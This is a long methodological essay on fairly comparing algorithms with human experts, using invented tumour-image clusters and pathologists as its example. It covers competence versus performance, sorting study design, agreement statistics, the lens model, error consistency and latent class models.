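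Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows or can do (competence) from what it does under particular conditions (performance). An English speaker who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know the grammar but run out of working memory. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines should make the same distinction, as psychologists already do with infants and animals.

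Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they know something about gravity, and that they drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than because they don't expect them to fall. A fair test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

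Firestone gives three guidelines for fair comparisons, each based on experiments in image recognition:

1. Put human-like limits on the machine.
2. Put machine-like limits on people.
3. Fit the task to each of them, even if the tasks then differ.

Elsayed and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that networks mislabel, using networks with human-like limits. The alterations had to work even after the image passed through a model of the human retina. To make several such networks label a cat as a dog, the alterations had to add features that look dog-like to people too, and people who saw the images briefly also classified them as dogs. So part of the apparent difference in how people and networks process images came from the eye. The screen can matter too, because some alterations are too small to change what an ordinary 8-bit display shows.

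The case for giving people machine-like limits comes from patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". The networks have to pick from a fixed list, whereas a person can answer "grey bars on a swirling background". In the experiment by Zhou and Firestone mentioned earlier, people who also had to pick from a list often agreed with the network. They could choose "crossword puzzle" without believing that the picture showed one, because the other labels fitted worse. The network's label may also mean only that the other labels fitted worse.

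A comparison can also be unfair when people and networks do identical tasks. In one experiment, researchers selected small patches of photographs by testing people, then tested networks on the same patches. People recognised the patches almost perfectly down to a critical size and hardly at all below it, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. This seemed to show that only people rely on discrete features. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing networks instead, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. The informative patches still differed between people and networks, but Firestone considers that a smaller difference than the one first claimed.

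Some differences between people and networks remain after such checks. In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. People learned one of the problems from six examples, but the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone accepts this as a real difference between people and networks of that design, because neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain it.

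Whether to equalise the conditions for the tissue images depends on the question. The evaluators should give pathologists only the images the algorithm had if they want to test whether pathologists can see the difference between A and B. If they want to test whether a hospital would do better with the clusters than with its pathologists, they should let the pathologists work as usual, with the whole slide and the patient's history, because a pathologist who does badly with isolated images may do well with whole slides.

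### Holding people and machines to the same standard

The human side of a comparison often gets less scrutiny than the machine. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls one version of this bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds by human standards while exaggerating how well people meet those standards. In some studies of animal cognition, children sat on a caregiver's lap during the test while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. Critics who say that neural networks need far more examples than people do can similarly undercount human experience. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. At ten to twelve images per second, that is 6,000 to 7,200 images, which the brain may replay during sleep. Buckner suggests counting the session as tens of thousands of examples instead of one.

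Evaluators could make the same mistake by rejecting a cluster because some images move out of it in a second run, without checking how often pathologists change their minds. They could also make it by rejecting a cluster because nobody can explain it, although experts can't always explain their own judgements accurately either.

A weakness in an algorithm can still be serious even if people share it. Pathologists make different mistakes, and a second opinion catches some of them, but an algorithm installed in 50 hospitals could make the same mistake in every one. Evaluators should measure pathologists and the algorithm in the same way, but they may reasonably set a higher standard for the algorithm.

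Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two related biases. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is treating a failure as proof of missing competence when something incidental to the task caused it. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a prompt with a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

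The way researchers ask a question can also be an obstacle. Hu and Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. They asked the model which of two sentences was better, and they compared the probabilities it assigned to each. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because it didn't require the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar. Similarly, a pathologist who must name and justify each group may avoid groups that are visible but hard to describe. It is better to ask pathologists to sort first and describe the groups afterwards.

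Evaluators could blame almost any failure on some incidental obstacle, so they should accept such an explanation only if removing the obstacle improves the result, as it did in Lampinen's study.

### When a different strategy is a reason for doubt

The other bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it succeeds differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. A network that has learned a general method is competent even if people add differently, but one that relies on a huge table of memorised sums is not, because it can't handle sums outside the table. They conclude that competence depends on how general and flexible the strategy is, not how human it is.

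An ordinary test may fail to distinguish the two networks. Suppose the table contains 99% of the million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. It will get about 99% of sums in that range right and every sum of two four-digit numbers wrong, so someone has to test numbers outside the range to tell the networks apart. For the tissue clusters, that means testing on data from new hospitals, scanners and stains.

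We think this is right about competence, but it leaves out a practical reason for caution. Pathologists have long experience of when their own cues mislead them, but when an algorithm uses unknown cues, nobody knows which changes will affect it. The defect detector in the previous section got much worse after a change of resizing software. That change would hardly have affected a human inspector, so a list of tests based on human weaknesses would probably have omitted it.

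An unfamiliar strategy is therefore a reason to test the clusters under a wider range of conditions. It becomes a reason to doubt them if they fail after a change that shouldn't matter, or if nobody can test them under the conditions in which a hospital will use them. If A and B keep separating high-risk from low-risk patients at new hospitals, the fact that pathologists would have used other cues is not a further objection.

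However, when the aim is to model human perception, a network that uses a different strategy from people fails even if the strategy works perfectly. Much of the research that Firestone discusses is about whether networks see as people do.

### Choices in a sorting study

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. Clustering has no built-in standard, so the standard has to come from the declared aim. If evaluators judge the algorithm on recurrence but ask pathologists to "group images that look alike", the two are doing different tasks. Free sorting of this kind is useful for learning what pathologists notice unprompted, but a stated criterion, such as "separate high from low risk of recurrence", better matches the aim. Evaluators who want both should ask for the free sorting first, because thinking about recurrence could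 change what a pathologist notices.

If the pathologists must make exactly two groups, their groups are easy to compare with A and B, but they may have to put images they consider distinct in the same group. A good compromise is to let them make as many groups as they like, record the result, and then ask them to merge the groups until two remain.

The pathologists and the algorithm should get the same images at the same magnification, chosen at random rather than as textbook examples. The evaluators should also check the file format, because a 16-bit file stores 65,536 levels of each colour and an 8-bit screen shows only 256, so each level on the screen covers 256 levels in the file. If the algorithm reads 16-bit files, the evaluators can convert the images to 8-bit and cluster them again. If clusters A and B disappear, the pathologists could not have seen the difference between them.

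The k-means algorithm uses all 200 images to form its final clusters and can reassign each image many times. A pathologist who sees one image at a time and can't revise earlier decisions has a harder task. The evaluators should let pathologists look through the whole set first, move images between groups and take as long as they want, and should record how long they take.

The pathologists should work independently, without seeing cluster labels or file names that reveal the hospital. The first few images can influence how someone sorts the rest, so each pathologist should get the images in a different random order. Otherwise, two pathologists might agree only because they saw the same images first. The evaluators can also include 20 images twice. If a pathologist puts two of the 20 in different groups the second time, self-agreement is 90%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.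 This roughly indicates how much of the disagreement between pathologists comes from each one's own inconsistency.

### Sorting compared with judging pairs

Sorting a large set is difficult even under good conditions. Grimmer and King (2009), in *Quantitative Discovery from Qualitative Information*, note that working memory holds only about four to seven items. In a common manual method they discuss, a person starts with very fine categories and repeatedly merges the two most similar. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 possible categories, so the person would have to compare 523,776 pairs before the first merge.

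Grimmer and King therefore asked people to judge two documents at a time, as unrelated (1), loosely related (2) or closely related (3). In one experiment, they took 25 of 100 essays on political science and paired each with another essay in four ways. Two evaluators then rated the pairs without knowing where they came from:

| How the second essay was chosen | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Closest by word counts, according to a computer | 2.24 |
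| Closest, according to people | 2.06 |
| At random from the same hand-made cluster | 1.58 |
| At random from all the essays | 1.38 |

The evaluators rated the computer's choices above those their own groups had made by hand. They could recognise a closely related pair when they saw it, but had trouble finding one among 99 candidates. However, the experiment was small. If ratings vary by about 0.7 points from pair to pair, the standard error of the difference between the top two rows is about 0.2, larger than the difference itself. The comparison with hand-made clusters was also uneven, because it compared the computer's closest match with a random member of a cluster.

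Pair judgements can also measure the quality of a whole clustering. Grimmer and King define this quality as the average rating of pairs from the same cluster minus the average rating of pairs from different clusters. They used their software to cluster a senator's press releases, sentences from a presidential address and Reuters news stories, then compared each clustering with existing categories for the same texts. The software's clusterings had higher quality in all three cases. Grimmer and King chose each clustering from many that the software produced, so this is evidence for people and computers working together more than for an algorithm alone.

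Each cluster of tissue images gets 80% of its images from one hospital, so both images come from the same hospital in about 68% of same-cluster pairs but 32% of different-cluster pairs. Pathologists might rate same-cluster pairs as more similar just because the stains match, so both images in every pair should come from the same hospital.

Suppose the pathologists rate 100 same-cluster pairs at 2.0 on average and 100 different-cluster pairs at 1.9. With the same variation of 0.7 points, the quality of A and B is 0.1, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.3. If a similar test with types X and Y gives 0.6, that would show that the pathologists can do the task and make poor viewing conditions a less likely explanation for the low score of A and B.

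Each method has a different use:

| Task | What evaluators can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free sorting | Which differences experts notice, and how many groups they make | Experts may use different criteria, so low agreement is hard to interpret |
| Forced sorting | Whether experts reach the same groups under the same restrictions | The restrictions may hide distinctions or create artificial ones |
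| Judging pairs | Whether items in a cluster look more alike than items in different clusters | It produces no grouping, and misses any similarity that experts can't see |

### Sorting notebooks into four groups

Notrix is a tool for exploring computational notebooks, documents that combine code, text and results. It labels each part of a notebook with a stage of work, such as feature engineering or model evaluation, and clusters notebooks with similar sequences of stages. In *NOTRIX*, Su, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the clusters with six sets of 18 notebooks, each set drawn from four clusters. They had two outside researchers with backgrounds in computer science sort every set into exactly four groups, with instructions to put notebooks with similar workflows together. The researchers worked independently and saw each notebook as coloured stripes showing its stages, with the notebooks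 in shuffled positions and the cluster labels hidden.

The team compared the algorithm with each annotator, and the annotators with each other:

| Measure | Algorithm and annotator | Annotator and annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Best-match accuracy | 63.9% | 60.2% |
| ARI | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Best-match accuracy pairs up the groups of two sortings to maximise their overlap, then calculates the share of items that match. Normalised mutual information measures how much can be inferred about an item's group in one sorting from its group in the other. Chance agreement gives scores above zero on both measures. We roughly estimate that two unrelated sortings of 18 items into four similar-sized groups would score a little over 40% on the first and about 0.2 on the second.

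The design follows most of the advice above. Su and colleagues treat neither annotator as ground truth, and conclude only that the algorithm's sorting corresponds to one person's about as well as another person's does. With six sets, the small differences in the table mean little.

Matching the annotators also isn't a demanding test, because they agreed with each other only weakly (an ARI of 0.27). They saw the notebooks only as sequences of stages, the same representation that the algorithm used. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whether people who read the code would think that sequences of stages are the right thing to compare.

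### Whose judgements the algorithm resembles

The choice of experts can greatly affect the judgements collected. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that are visible in brain activity. One marked 48 arousals and another marked 212 on the same two recordings. The average kappa between pairs of scorers, including the clinical labels that came with the recordings, was only 0.12. This probably understates their agreement, because the team computed kappa only over moments that at least two scorers had marked, which excluded the long stretches that everyone left blank.

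The AI in this study was supervised. It had learned from the labels of about five clinicians, with one clinician labelling each recording. Kraft and colleagues compared it with the professionals against two standards: those clinical labels, and a consensus that gave more weight to scorers who seemed more reliable. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of marks that are correct with the share of true events that were found (1 is perfect):

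| Standard | AI | Professionals alone | Professionals with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of the kind used in training | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Consensus | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The AI is far better than the professionals by the first standard and slightly worse by the consensus, though the latter difference isn't statistically significant. On a timeline of everyone's marks, the AI's marks looked close to the clinical labels, as one would expect from its training. The consensus wasn't neutral either, because the professionals' own marks helped create it.

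An unsupervised algorithm is trained without labels, but its clusters can still come to reflect one expert's judgement if its developers chose the settings whose clusters that expert liked best. The pathologists in a sorting study should therefore have had no part in developing the clusters.

The last column of the table is a good reason to hide cluster labels. After seeing the AI's suggestions, the professionals agreed more with the labels it had learned from, but no more with the consensus. If pathologists saw the labels A and B before sorting the images, their agreement with the clusters could rise in the same way without their judgement improving.

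The study also includes an example of performance understating competence. The team had set the AI to miss as few arousals as possible, accepting more false alarms. When they raised the threshold for marking an arousal from 0.11 to 0.29, without changing the network, the AI's score against the consensus rose from 0.51 to 0.59, slightly above the professionals' average. They found the new threshold using test data, so the 0.59 is not a fair result, but it shows that a different threshold could have changed the ranking.

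### Why agreement among experts is only a reference level

The two pathologists in the invented example have a kappa of 0.70. An algorithm could score higher than this, and the pathologists' agreement doesn't show that they are mostly right.

Suppose first, as in the earlier model, that each pathologist independently gets about 92% of images right. An algorithm that sorted every image correctly would agree with each pathologist on about 92% of images, for a kappa of about 0.84. It would agree with the pathologists more often than they agree with each other, because only the pathologist would make errors in each comparison.

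Now suppose the pathologists agree on 170 images but are both wrong about 40 of these because they learned the same faulty rule. They disagree on the other 30, and each is right about 15 of them. Their kappa is still 0.70. A perfect algorithm would agree with each pathologist on $130+15=145$ images, or 72.5%, for a kappa of 0.45. An algorithm that copied the 40 shared mistakes and got everything else right would agree with each of them on 185 images, for a kappa of 0.85.

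The worse algorithm therefore looks much better, and nobody could detect the problem from these sortings alone. Pathologists could realistically share mistakes, since they learn from the same textbooks and a whole profession can overlook a pattern for years, as happened with differentiated dysplasia. Recruiting pathologists who trained in different places may expose some of these mistakes, but not those the whole profession makes.

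## Work out why the algorithm and the experts disagree

Suppose the evaluators compare clusters A and B with Pathologist 1's sorting, matching A with X, and find:

| | Pathologist 1: X | Pathologist 1: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Cluster B | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Pathologist 2's sorting gives the same counts. The algorithm agrees with each pathologist on 120 of 200 images, so $\kappa=(0.6-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.20$. It puts $2\binom{60}{2}+2\binom{40}{2}=5{,}100$ pairs together that each pathologist also puts together, which gives

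$$\text{ARI}=\frac{5{,}100-4{,}925}{9{,}900-4{,}925}\approx0.04$$

The kappa between the two pathologists was 0.70.

These counts also determine how the three sortings fit together. The pathologists disagree about 30 images, and the algorithm must agree with exactly one of them on each. That accounts for 30 of its 240 agreements. The other 210 come from images where it agrees with both, so there are 105 of those:

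| | Images |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 105 |
| The algorithm disagrees with both pathologists | 65 |
| Pathologist 1 disagrees with the other two | 15 |
| Pathologist 2 disagrees with the other two | 15 |

Independent errors by the pathologists can't explain the 65 images. If the algorithm were always right and each pathologist were wrong about a separate random 40% of images, both would be wrong about only 32 images, and they would agree with each other 52% of the time instead of 85%. The pathologists must both be relying on something that the algorithm doesn't use, which could be a valid cue or a mistaken one.

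The weak agreement between the algorithm and the pathologists is probably not chance, because unrelated sortings would agree this well less than 1% of the time, even with clusters paired to types in whichever way gives more agreement. But differences between the hospitals could explain all of it. Suppose two-thirds of the X images come from Hospital 1. Cluster A contains 80 images from Hospital 1 and 20 from Hospital 2, so if clusters and types were unrelated within each hospital, A would still contain about $80\times\tfrac23+20\times\tfrac13=60$ X images. The evaluators should compute kappa separately for each hospital. If it is near zero in both, the overall agreement comes from which hospital the images came from.

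### Different cues or inconsistent judgement

Two people can disagree because they rely on different cues, or because they rely on the same cues but apply them inconsistently. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model helps to separate these causes. It treats a judgement as an inference from cues, and researchers usually write it as a weighted sum, as in *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which uses it to compare language models with organisations:

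$$J=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i C_i$$

Here $J$ is the judgement, each $C_i$ is a cue, and each $\beta_i$ is the weight that the judge gives that cue. Researchers originally used the model to compare a judge's judgements with the truth. In the 1960s, Kenneth Hammond applied it to disagreements between two people, which doesn't require a known truth.

To use it on the tissue images, the evaluators would list some cues, such as nucleus width and gland shape, and measure them in every image. A pathologist would rate how strongly each image resembles type X. For the algorithm, the evaluators could use how much closer the image is to the centre of A than to the centre of B. They would then fit a linear regression to each set of scores, using the same cues. An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 splits the agreement between the two judges into two parts:

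$$r=G\,R_1R_2+C\sqrt{1-R_1^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_2^2}$$

- $r$ is the correlation between the two judges' scores.
- $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how well the listed cues predict each judge's scores. Each is the correlation between the judge's actual scores and the scores that the regression predicts.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predicted scores. It is 1 if both judges use the cues with the same relative weights.
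- $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the scores that the regressions don't predict.

The equation has only two terms because the unpredicted part of a judge's scores is uncorrelated with every listed cue, and so with both sets of predictions. This leaves only the correlation between the two predicted parts and the correlation between the two unpredicted parts.

If $C$ is zero, an agreement of 0.45 could arise in at least two ways:

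| | $G$ | $R$ of algorithm | $R$ of expert | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, inconsistent expert | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Different weights, consistent expert | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

These cases need different remedies. Suppose the inconsistency in the first row is random, and the expert rates every image four times without remembering the earlier ratings. Averaging the four ratings would raise the expert's $R$ from 0.5 to about 0.76, and agreement with the algorithm from 0.45 to 0.68. In the second row, averaging would change nothing. Only outside evidence could help decide whether the expert's weights or the algorithm's are better.

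Two judges can have a high $G$ even if they use different cues. If one relies only on nucleus width and the other only on how dark the nuclei are, $G$ equals the correlation between those two cues. If that correlation is 0.8 at one hospital and 0.2 at another, the judges will look similar at the first hospital and different at the second, although neither has changed.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe $R^2$ as a measure of how consistently a judge uses cues, and $1-R^2$ as inconsistency. That is reasonable for people if the list of cues is good. But a fitted clustering algorithm gives the same image the same score every time, so a low $R$ means that it uses something not on the list, or uses the listed cues in a way that a weighted sum can't capture. The same may be true of a pathologist. Repeating some images, as the previous section recommended, would help to check this, because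 a pathologist with a low $R$ who gives the same ratings twice is probably using an unlisted cue.

The weights can also reveal specific errors that a low accuracy score would not expose. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the lens model to language models that judged whether a message came from an AI or a person. The human messages in its data contained more long words, but after post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, several models treated long words as a sign of AI authorship. For Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between average word length and the judgement rose from −0.04 to 0.24.

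Asking experts which cues they use does not replace the regression. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) points out that people's stated weights often only partly match the weights estimated from their judgements, and that a poor match has several possible causes. The experts may lack insight into their own judgement or judge inconsistently, or the researchers may have measured different cues from the ones the experts had in mind. If a pathologist reports relying on "disordered glands" and the evaluators measure only gland size, a poor match is weak evidence that the pathologist lacks insight or judges inconsistently.

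### When nobody can list the cues

The lens model works best when the evaluators can list the cues, which is exactly what they can't do for an unreadable cluster. Suppose they list ten familiar cues and find an $R$ of 0.8 for the pathologist, an $R$ of 0.3 for the algorithm, and a $G$ of 0.5. The correlation between the two sortings, coded as 0 and 1, is 0.20, the same as kappa, because all the groups are of equal size. The listed cues account for $0.5\times0.8\times0.3=0.12$ of this. The remaining 0.08 requires

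$$C=\frac{0.08}{\sqrt{1-0.8^2}\,\sqrt{1-0.3^2}}\approx0.14$$

The low $R$ for the algorithm suggests that most of what separates A from B isn't on the list. The positive $C$ suggests that the pathologist may respond slightly to some of these unlisted differences without having named them. This is weak evidence, because with 200 images the standard error of $C$ is about 0.07. The algorithm and the pathologist might also use a listed cue in the same non-linear way, such as by responding only to very large nuclei, which would also raise $C$.

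The evaluators could use the algorithm's own measurements as the cues instead. If a network produces 128 numbers per image, as in the mesothelioma atlas, these will probably predict the algorithm's scores very well. But a regression with 128 cues and 200 images explains about 64% of the variance even in pure noise, an $R$ of 0.80. *Represented but misread* deals with this kind of problem by also reporting $R$ and $G$ from data the regression had not seen. Even with enough images, $G$ would show only how closely the two judges' uses of the 128 numbers match, not what those numbers measure.

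Changing the images is more informative at that point. If blurring fine texture moves many images between clusters but doesn't affect the pathologists' ratings, the evaluators have found part of the difference between the algorithm and the pathologists without having to name it first.

### Error consistency

If the true answers are known for some items, the evaluators can check whether the algorithm and the experts make mistakes on the same ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this called error consistency. They mark each judge's answer to each item as right or wrong and compute kappa on those marks. The observed agreement $p_o$ is then the share of items that both judges get right or both get wrong. If the judges' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is

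$$p_e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and kappa follows from the usual formula.

Suppose a genetic test reveals the true type of 100 tumours, and a pathologist and an algorithm each classify 80 correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right about 64 tumours and both wrong about 4, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e=0.68$. If they are in fact both wrong about 12, they are both right about 72, and $\kappa=(0.84-0.68)/0.32=0.5$. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second they misclassify more of the same tumours than chance would predict.

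Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image-recognition networks and found that the networks' errors were much more like one another's than like people's. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average error consistency between two people was 0.33. It was only 0.07 between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, and no lower between people and ResNet-50, an ordinary network. The error consistency between the two networks was 0.71.

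As the researchers recognise, similar errors don't prove that strategies are similar. Two computer programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. Similar strategies don't always produce similar errors either, although the researchers regard similar errors as necessary. Two pathologists who follow the same rule and make only random slips will make those slips on different images, so their error consistency could be close to zero. A pathologist's error consistency with their own earlier answers would be a useful comparison.

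Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found further problems with error consistency. If one judge is always right, it is zero whatever the other judge does, because they share no errors. It also can't be high when the judges' accuracies are very different. An algorithm with 95% accuracy and a pathologist with 60% can't have an error consistency above 0.15, even if the pathologist is wrong on every item the algorithm gets wrong.

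Klein and colleagues interpret an error consistency of 0.5 between two equally accurate judges as the score expected if one copied half of the other's right-or-wrong results and was otherwise independent. They also show that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 items, a 95% confidence interval can span 0.2, so they recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%. When they added confidence intervals to an earlier comparison of 52 networks with people, the gap between networks and people remained, but many differences between networks were too small to be reliable.

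*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers another refinement, which uses the probability that each judge gives to each possible answer and accounts for which wrong answer they choose. The choice of wrong answer matters if there are several tumour types, because two judges can then both be wrong and still disagree, which is impossible if the only types are X and Y.

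Networks have become much more accurate since 2020, but not always more similar to people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on recognising objects from their silhouettes. They found that 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those matched the error consistency between people. Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy doesn't constrain error consistency. This conflicts with the limits that Klein and colleagues describe, so higher accuracy may have lowered some models' scores. Higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the four models that matched the consistency between people were also more accurate than people. The test used only 80 silhouettes, so it is also hard to be sure which models belong among the four.

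### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most evaluators of unreadable clusters have no true answers at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates anyway. The method assumes that every item has a true but hidden type, and works roughly as follows:

1. Make a first guess at each item's true type, for instance by majority vote.
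2. Use the guesses to estimate how often each rater mistakes one type for another.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each type for each item, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true type is fixed. If one rater misclassifies a type X tumour, that must not make another rater more likely to misclassify the same tumour.

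Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why estimating raters' error rates usually takes three raters when the true categories are unknown. With two categories, each rater has two error rates, one for each category, and the share of items in each category is also unknown. Two raters therefore leave five unknowns, but their four possible combinations of answers give only three independent proportions. Three raters leave seven unknowns and give seven independent proportions.

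Hui and Walter's method needs only two raters or tests if two populations are available. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors must be independent. The two hospitals can't serve as the two populations if one hospital's slides are harder to read, because the pathologists won't be equally accurate at both.

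In the tissue example, the algorithm can serve as the third rater. Suppose that X and Y are equally common, that each rater is equally accurate for both types, and that all errors are independent. Two raters with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ then agree if both are right or both are wrong, and their expected kappa is

$$\kappa_{12}=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

The pathologists are equally accurate, because the algorithm agrees equally often with each. Their kappa of 0.70 gives $2p-1=\sqrt{0.70}\approx0.84$, so each is 92% accurate, as in the earlier model. For the algorithm, $2p-1=0.20/0.84\approx0.24$, so it is about 62% accurate. On this account, the pathologists are right about roughly 64 of the 65 images on which the algorithm disagrees with both of them.

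### The same table with the opposite conclusion

Now suppose the algorithm is always right. Both pathologists are then right about the 105 images (52.5%) on which all three agree, and both are wrong about the 65 images (32.5%) on which the algorithm disagrees with both. Exactly one is right about each of the other 30. Each pathologist is therefore right 60% of the time, and every number in the tables stays the same.

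The pathologists' errors are no longer independent in this case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that measures the dependence. If two judges have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}\sqrt{e_2(1-e_2)}$$

With error rates of 40%, independent errors would make both pathologists wrong about 16% of images. To reach 32.5%, $\rho$ must be about 0.69. Between these two extremes, many other combinations also fit the table, if the algorithm's errors are independent of the pathologists':

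| Correlation between the pathologists' errors | Accuracy of each pathologist | Accuracy of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 70% |
| 0.69 | 60% | 100% |

The algorithm is more accurate than the pathologists only if the correlation is above about 0.63, which is high. For judges of equal accuracy, this correlation is the same as error consistency, and the people in the study by Geirhos and colleagues averaged 0.33 with one another. Pathologists who learned from the same textbooks may well share more errors than people recognising everyday objects do. From this table alone, we would still favour the pathologists, but only modestly, and the figure of 92% is certainly too precise.

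If some true answers became available, we could tell the two extreme cases apart by measuring the error consistency between the pathologists, which is zero in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The error consistency between the algorithm and a pathologist wouldn't help, because it is zero in both cases. In the first, their errors are independent, and in the second, the algorithm makes no errors.

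Real data can be just as ambiguous. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The second radiologist disagreed with the others most often, and the method estimated that this radiologist missed 36% of true cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two. Walter and Irwig note that the second radiologist may have used different criteria, and that the results also fit correlated errors by the first and third. In the tissue example, the algorithm's disagreement with the experts could likewise come from its own errors, different criteria, or errors the experts share.

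With more raters, evaluators can check the assumption that raters' errors are independent, but the usual checks are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four medical tests, in which only the first two had correlated errors. Standard checks identified that pair in 10–12% of data sets, and wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests as correlated in 50–65%. Assuming independence also led to overestimates of the correlated tests' sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects, by a median of 9 percentage points. So if two pathologists tend to make the same mistakes, the analysis may overestimate their accuracy and wrongly indicate that other raters' errors are correlated.

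Newer methods let some errors be correlated, but the evaluators generally have to decide in advance which ones. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that the simpler assumption that errors are independent, even when wrong, was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. For the tissue images, the estimate of 62% is therefore more useful than calling the algorithm wrong whenever it disagrees with Pathologist 1, but it should appear beside the other rows of the table.

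Contradictions can prove that errors exist without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of language models about opposite claims, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models both accept both, they have made the same mistake. Evaluators could do something similar by showing the pathologists a mirrored copy of each image. If both change their answers for the same image, both have been wrong about it at least once. But this can't expose a mistake they make consistently, such as one caused by a rule they both learned from a textbook. Gorbett and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about which claims are true, the answers can't establish any more shared error than the contradictions do.

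Recruiting more varied raters may also help less than hoped. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 in one version of the test, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The drop was small because much of the overlap came from each model's own error rate.

All these estimates assume that each image has one true type and that every rater is trying to identify it. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that Dawid and Skene's method treated legitimate disagreement about whether material was unsafe as incompetence. This problem is especially likely with a clustering algorithm, because it was not set up to find X and Y. If A and B separate tumours by how fast they grow, and X and Y separate them by the tissue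 they started in, an accuracy of 62% only measures how well growth rate predicts the tissue of origin. The next section uses patients' outcomes, which could show whether either distinction matters for recurrence.

### When the experts lack a concept

A cluster might also reflect a concept that experts lack and that would change how they understand their existing concepts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by their distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole always means moving away from the other. But a traveller who descends towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both poles at once, which seems impossible to someone without the concept of depth.

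Parisini and colleagues measure distances along a sphere at the traveller's depth. At any fixed depth, the two distances have a correlation of −1. If travellers are spread evenly in all directions and over depths down to half the Earth's radius, the correlation weakens to about −0.68. Someone who didn't know about depth might conclude that the two distances were poorly measured.

They define frustration by comparing signs. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between two known concepts $r$ and $l$, and let $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ be their similarities to a feature $j$ that an unsupervised method has found. The three are frustrated if

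$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl})\neq\operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}S_{lj})$$

In the example, both distances decrease with depth, so the product on the right is positive. On the surface, one distance rises as the other falls, although the positive product would lead us to expect them to rise and fall together.

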